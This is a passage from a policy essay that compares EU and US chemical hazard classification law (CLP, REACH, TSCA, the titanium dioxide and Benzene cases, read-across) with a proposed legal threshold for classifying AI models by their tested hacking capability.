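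Some criteria are numerical cut-offs. For poisons, the usual figure is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. For swallowed substances, category 3 covers doses from 50 to 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the dose is above 2,000, EU law does not classify the substance as poisonous when swallowed.

The categories for carcinogens depend on the strength of the evidence. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* explains that a substance can be a known, presumed or suspected human carcinogen. Scientists are less sure that a suspected carcinogen causes cancer, but it isn't necessarily weaker than a known one. An AI law could use similar categories. A model that reached 60 break-ins after fine-tuning would be known to cross the threshold of 50, while one that scored 38 and had never been fine-tuned might be suspected of crossing it. Cheap duties could begin at "suspected" and expensive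 ones at "known."

Often no single test is enough to classify a chemical, so the company has to use expert judgement to weigh all the evidence. The evidence can include accidents involving people, animal studies, experiments on cells and computer predictions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), which amended CLP, requires companies to assess a substance with several constituents partly by what they know about each one. For cancer and some other serious hazards, a negative test of the whole substance can't override evidence that a constituent is dangerous, but a positive test of the whole substance does count. Plant extracts are exempt for now, because some constituents may be hazardous in isolation but not in the extract.

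The same rule would make sense for a model that can find flaws and write attack code when an examiner tests each skill separately. Those results should still count if the model fails to complete a whole break-in. But they shouldn't automatically put the model over the threshold, since a model with both skills may be unable to combine them.

CLP doesn't require companies to run new tests for health or environmental hazards, so a company can leave a substance unclassified because nobody has studied it. For cancer and other particularly serious hazards, the EU can set a harmonised classification that every supplier must use. A national authority usually sends a proposal to ECHA, and companies and the public can comment. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment then gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission decides.

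### Expected forms and uses

Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008) requires companies to consider the forms in which they sell a substance and those in which it "can reasonably be expected to be used." Grinding a solid block of metal can produce dust that people inhale, so the European Chemicals Agency's guidance applies the criteria for inhalation hazards to the metal even when a company sells it only in blocks, although the blocks may not need a warning label. A substance may also need a classification because it turns into something more dangerous on contact with air.

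An official assessing an AI system could treat scaffolding the same way. If a company sells a model only in a chat window, but customers routinely connect such models to a command line, the command line would be part of the expected use.

ECHA also recognises in its guidance that a test may be negative because the substance is harmless or because the test animals did not absorb it. ECHA assumes that every substance can be absorbed to some extent, and a supplier that wants an exemption for non-absorption needs robust evidence. The default allowance for weak elicitation suggested earlier would work the same way.

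The comparison fails for criminal use. Under the guidance, "reasonably expected use" includes accidents and foreseeable misuse, but not "abuse such as criminal or suicidal uses." (ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases New Edition of CLP Criteria Application Guidance* (2024) reports that ECHA has since replaced this edition.) A hacking threshold exists because of criminals, so an AI law that borrowed the phrase would have to include criminal use explicitly.

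### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In May 2016, the French agency ANSES proposed classifying it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017, ECHA's committee agreed on the lower category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted that classification in a regulation dated October 2019 and published in February 2020.

The entry covered only powder in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres across or smaller. According to a note reproduced in the EU General Court's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to significantly impair their lungs' ability to clear it.

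Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. The dispute centred on a study in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Such a study is unreliable if the dose overloads the rats' lungs too much, so the committee estimated how full the lungs were, using the density of single particles. But very small particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense, so the same weight of dust takes up more room. For example, 10 milligrams of dust fill 2.5 cubic millimetres at a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, but 5 cubic millimetres at half that density.

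In November 2022, the General Court annulled the classification in case T-279/20 and two related cases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the General Court gave two reasons. The committee had made a manifest error in accepting the study without taking the clumping into account, and titanium dioxide did not have the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer that the law required for the classification.

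France and the Commission appealed in cases C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P, and the classification stayed in force during the appeals. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, writing that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists" (quoted in Kila 2025, *Titanium Dioxide*).

The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 1 August 2025. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the General Court went too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate. The annulment was still justified because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account.

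Ćapeta thought the committee had known about the clumping but had explained its choice of density badly. According to Kila, however, the judges found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had considered the clumping when it chose the density. A few paragraphs of explanation might therefore have saved the classification on this point. Bailleux, a legal scholar, criticises the judgment for relying on conceptual distinctions to avoid a genuine review of scientific errors. A court can hardly fault a committee for overlooking clumping without first deciding that clumping matters, which is a scientific judgement.

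AI officials should take the case as a warning about test settings. If an examiner knows that attackers can afford 50 million tokens per attempt but tests with 2.5 million, the examiner has to explain why in the file. Judges who defer to the agency on the science, as they did in *Pfizer*, may still cancel a ruling that leaves out the explanation.

### Does a hazard have to be intrinsic?

The General Court read "intrinsic properties" literally, as those that a substance has "in and of itself." Titanium dioxide's danger didn't qualify, because it came only from particles of a certain size, in a certain form, and in amounts large enough to overload the lungs. Ćapeta preferred a broader reading that included hazards arising from a substance's form, physical state or use. The Court of Justice didn't choose between the two readings, because the first error was enough to decide the case.

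RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, regrets that the term remains undefined but supports the classification as a precaution, because current knowledge can't rule out lung tumours in people after high exposure. Other scientists argue that rat lungs respond differently and that people are unlikely to inhale enough dust. How much people inhale is a question of risk, so it wouldn't normally affect a hazard classification.

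The literal reading would be useless for AI models. A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it, so every score depends on some kind of scaffold. Scores also depend on the number of tokens, much as a poison's effect depends on the dose. A law that covered only a model's "intrinsic" capability would probably leave officials arguing over which scaffold was basic enough to ignore.

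The broad reading needs a limit, because even water is poisonous in large enough amounts. CLP limits it to reasonably expected use, and the draft clause for AI limits it by the two reference teams' skill, time and money.

A better objection to the classification is that many other fine dusts that dissolve poorly seem to affect rats' lungs in the same way, so the hazard might belong to fine dust in general and not to titanium dioxide. A developer could make a similar argument if ten different models all reached 60 break-ins with the same scaffold. Under the draft clause, none of the models crosses the threshold if the team could reach 60 with the scaffold alone, but all ten do if it needs any one of them, because the clause disregards substitutes. Likewise, a worker who inhales titanium dioxide dust is no safer just because another dust would have done the same harm.

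### Who has to produce the data

In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because of doubts about its safety. foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* says the European Food Safety Authority had concluded that the additive's safety could not be guaranteed, partly because the agency couldn't rule out damage to DNA. The substance's classification as a carcinogen failed because the authorities had handled the evidence badly. The two outcomes are consistent because a food additive needs permission, so doubt counts against it, whereas the authorities have to justify a harmonised classification.

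The slogan of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, is "no data, no market." A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, with more data required at higher tonnages. In the terms used earlier, this is a duty to produce evidence, not a burden of persuasion. Registration doesn't mean the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has found the substance safe, and authorities that want to restrict it generally still have to show an unacceptable risk.

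American workplace law put the burden of proof on the government in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene causes leukaemia, but there was little direct evidence about workers exposed to it at the legal limit of 10 parts per million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and cut the limit to 1 part per million, the lowest it considered feasible.

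The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that the agency first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. In his view, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might be. The agency didn't need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data.

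OSHA reissued the same limit in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the deaths it would prevent. The evidence was eventually sufficient, but workers waited seven years for the limit.

An AI agency would repeat OSHA's mistake if it reasoned that every model crosses the threshold because no test can prove a model harmless. The Benzene decision interpreted one statute, so Congress could place the burden on AI developers if it said so clearly. A more modest change would be a version of "no data, no market", which would require developers to submit a fine-tuning result and positive controls before release. The agency would still have to persuade a court that the model crosses the threshold.

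### "Insufficient information" as a third verdict

Under the original US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a new chemical 90 days before making it. If the agency did nothing, the company could start making it. The law didn't require safety tests, and in 2005 the EPA estimated that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. To order tests, the agency usually needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to get without tests.

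Since June 2016, Congress has required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. If the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, the agency must issue an order that restricts the chemical enough to protect against such a risk. The order can ban production until test results arrive, or allow it with conditions such as protective equipment.

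The GHS separately distinguishes a substance that doesn't meet the criteria from one with missing or inconclusive data. REACH requires companies to give one of three reasons when they leave a hazard unclassified. These reasons fit the break-in test well:

| Reason under REACH | Equivalent for a model | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Data are lacking | Nobody has tested the model's hacking ability | Order a test |
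| Data are inconclusive | It scored 20 with one attempt per program and no fine-tuning | Impose temporary limits and order a better test |
| Data are conclusive but not sufficient for classification | It scored 20 after fine-tuning and long attempts, and positive controls worked | Rule that it does not cross |

A chemical's label carries no warning in any of the three cases, so readers can't tell which one applies. A public register of AI rulings should show the reason as well as the outcome, or customers may take an untested model for one that passed.

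For a model in the second row, a temporary order might let the developer offer it as a hosted service but not publish the weights. This suits uncertain evidence better than forcing the agency to either clear the model or treat it as dangerous. But an official who fears blame will be tempted to call the evidence insufficient in every difficult case. The order should therefore name the missing test, the result that would clear the model and the date by which the agency must decide. If the evidence is still unclear by then, the agency rules against whichever side bears the burden of persuasion.

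### Read-across

Because few new chemicals come with test data, regulators often infer a chemical's hazards from those of similar ones, a method called read-across. An assessor picks one or more tested substances, explains why the untested one should behave like them, and checks the explanation against whatever data exist. The explanation might be that the body turns them all into the same toxic product. Under the 2024 amendment to CLP, authorities should propose harmonised classifications for whole groups of substances where this is possible and scientifically justified.

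Judging a chemical's toxicity only by its similarity in structure to other chemicals can be misleading. The solvent hexane damages nerves because the body converts it into a particular toxic compound. Pentane, with one fewer carbon atom, and heptane, with one more, are much less harmful to nerves. An assessor who had tested only those two would probably have predicted that hexane was safe too.

The AI equivalent is to infer a model's ability from its siblings, the models that the same developer built with similar data and methods. Suppose fine-tuning raised a small model from 18 break-ins to 40, and a large one from 45 to 75. Nobody has fine-tuned the medium-sized model, which scored 30. If fine-tuning also added 22 to 30 break-ins to its score, it would reach 52 to 60, above the threshold of 50. That estimate would justify at least a temporary order, and the developer could challenge it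 by fine-tuning the model.

Like a chemist, the official needs a reason to expect the sibling models to behave alike. If the developer trained all three on the same hacking exercises, the other two could plausibly show a similar gain, but if only the large model had that training, its gain is weak evidence about the others.

Read-across is much riskier as a way to clear a model. A new model may have learned something that its siblings did not, just as hexane has a toxic product that its neighbours lack. If the same examiner tested every sibling with the same weak scaffold, their low scores would all be unreliable for the same reason. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT agent with o3 on hacking, described earlier, likewise depended on how well the company had tested o3.

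### How these systems perform

The "no data, no market" rule has been hard to enforce. ECHA checks every registration for completeness, but it checks the quality of the contents in only a fraction of them. In 2018, about three-quarters of the dossiers it examined in detail lacked important safety information. ECHA often picks dossiers that look deficient, so the overall rate may be lower, but the substances in the deficient dossiers were already on the market. An AI agency that accepted a developer's file without examining the logs could easily have the same problem.

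Under self-classification, companies often submit different classifications for the same substance, according to the European Parliament and Council. Some differences are legitimate, for instance when two suppliers' products contain different impurities. Others arise because the companies used different data, disagreed about the evidence or never updated an old entry. ECHA warned in its 2017 guidance that no authority had verified the information in its inventory.

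The 2024 amendment requires a company to explain any departure from the most severe classification of the same substance. A similar rule would suit a downloadable AI model that many companies offer to customers. If one company's examiner got 60 break-ins and another's got 20, the second company would have to explain the difference. The most severe classification may still be wrong, so the rule should require an explanation rather than automatic agreement.

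The amendment also gives a company six months to change a label after a new evaluation that makes the classification more severe, but 18 months after one that makes it less severe. This favours caution only slightly, and an AI law could do the same by setting a shorter deadline for adding safeguards than for removing them. The EU has been slow to apply the changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) altered the dates from which parts of the amendment apply.

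Harmonised classification is more consistent but slow. The titanium dioxide case took more than nine years from the French proposal to the final judgment. The classification applied only from October 2021 to August 2025, and the case ended without settling what "intrinsic" means. Most AI models would be obsolete long before such a case finished.

The US EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical, but Congress's auditors found that from 2017 to 2022 it typically completed fewer than 10% of reviews on time, which they blamed partly on poor workforce planning. Allowing a third verdict of "insufficient information" adds work, because someone has to write the order, read the new data and decide again, so a legislature that adopts one without funding enough examiners will mostly create a backlog.

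### The dispute over hazard-based rules

Critics of hazard classification object that it ignores how much of a substance people encounter and often ignores how potent it is. In 2016, toxicologists led by Alan Boobis argued that hazard-based schemes for classifying carcinogens were outmoded, pointing out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency puts processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. The agency's categories reflect the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, but many people read them as a measure of how dangerous it is.

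This matters more because classification in the EU can trigger restrictions under other laws as well as a label, and some classifications may prevent a company from getting a pesticide approved. Critics also warn that companies may replace a well-studied hazardous substance with a poorly studied one. For example, when manufacturers removed bisphenol A from plastics and till receipts, many switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that turned out to raise similar concerns.

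Defenders reply that a substance's hazards change less than its uses. A regulator can't foresee every product that will contain a solvent or every warehouse accident, and firefighters need to know what is burning even if normal use is safe. A hazard ruling is also quicker because the authority doesn't have to study each use first. *Clarifications from the Court of Justice of the EU*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, welcomes a ruling that authorities identify substances of very high concern by their intrinsic properties, not their use. It argues that the industry's approach would have made the procedure "excessively heavy."

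The defenders have the better argument about the first ruling, because uses of a general-purpose AI model change even faster than uses of a solvent, and an official who had to predict them all before ruling might never finish. The critics have the better argument about what should follow from the ruling. A law that automatically banned every model above the threshold would treat a closely monitored service for hospitals and an anonymous download as equally dangerous. It could also push customers towards untested models, because those would have no adverse rulings against them.
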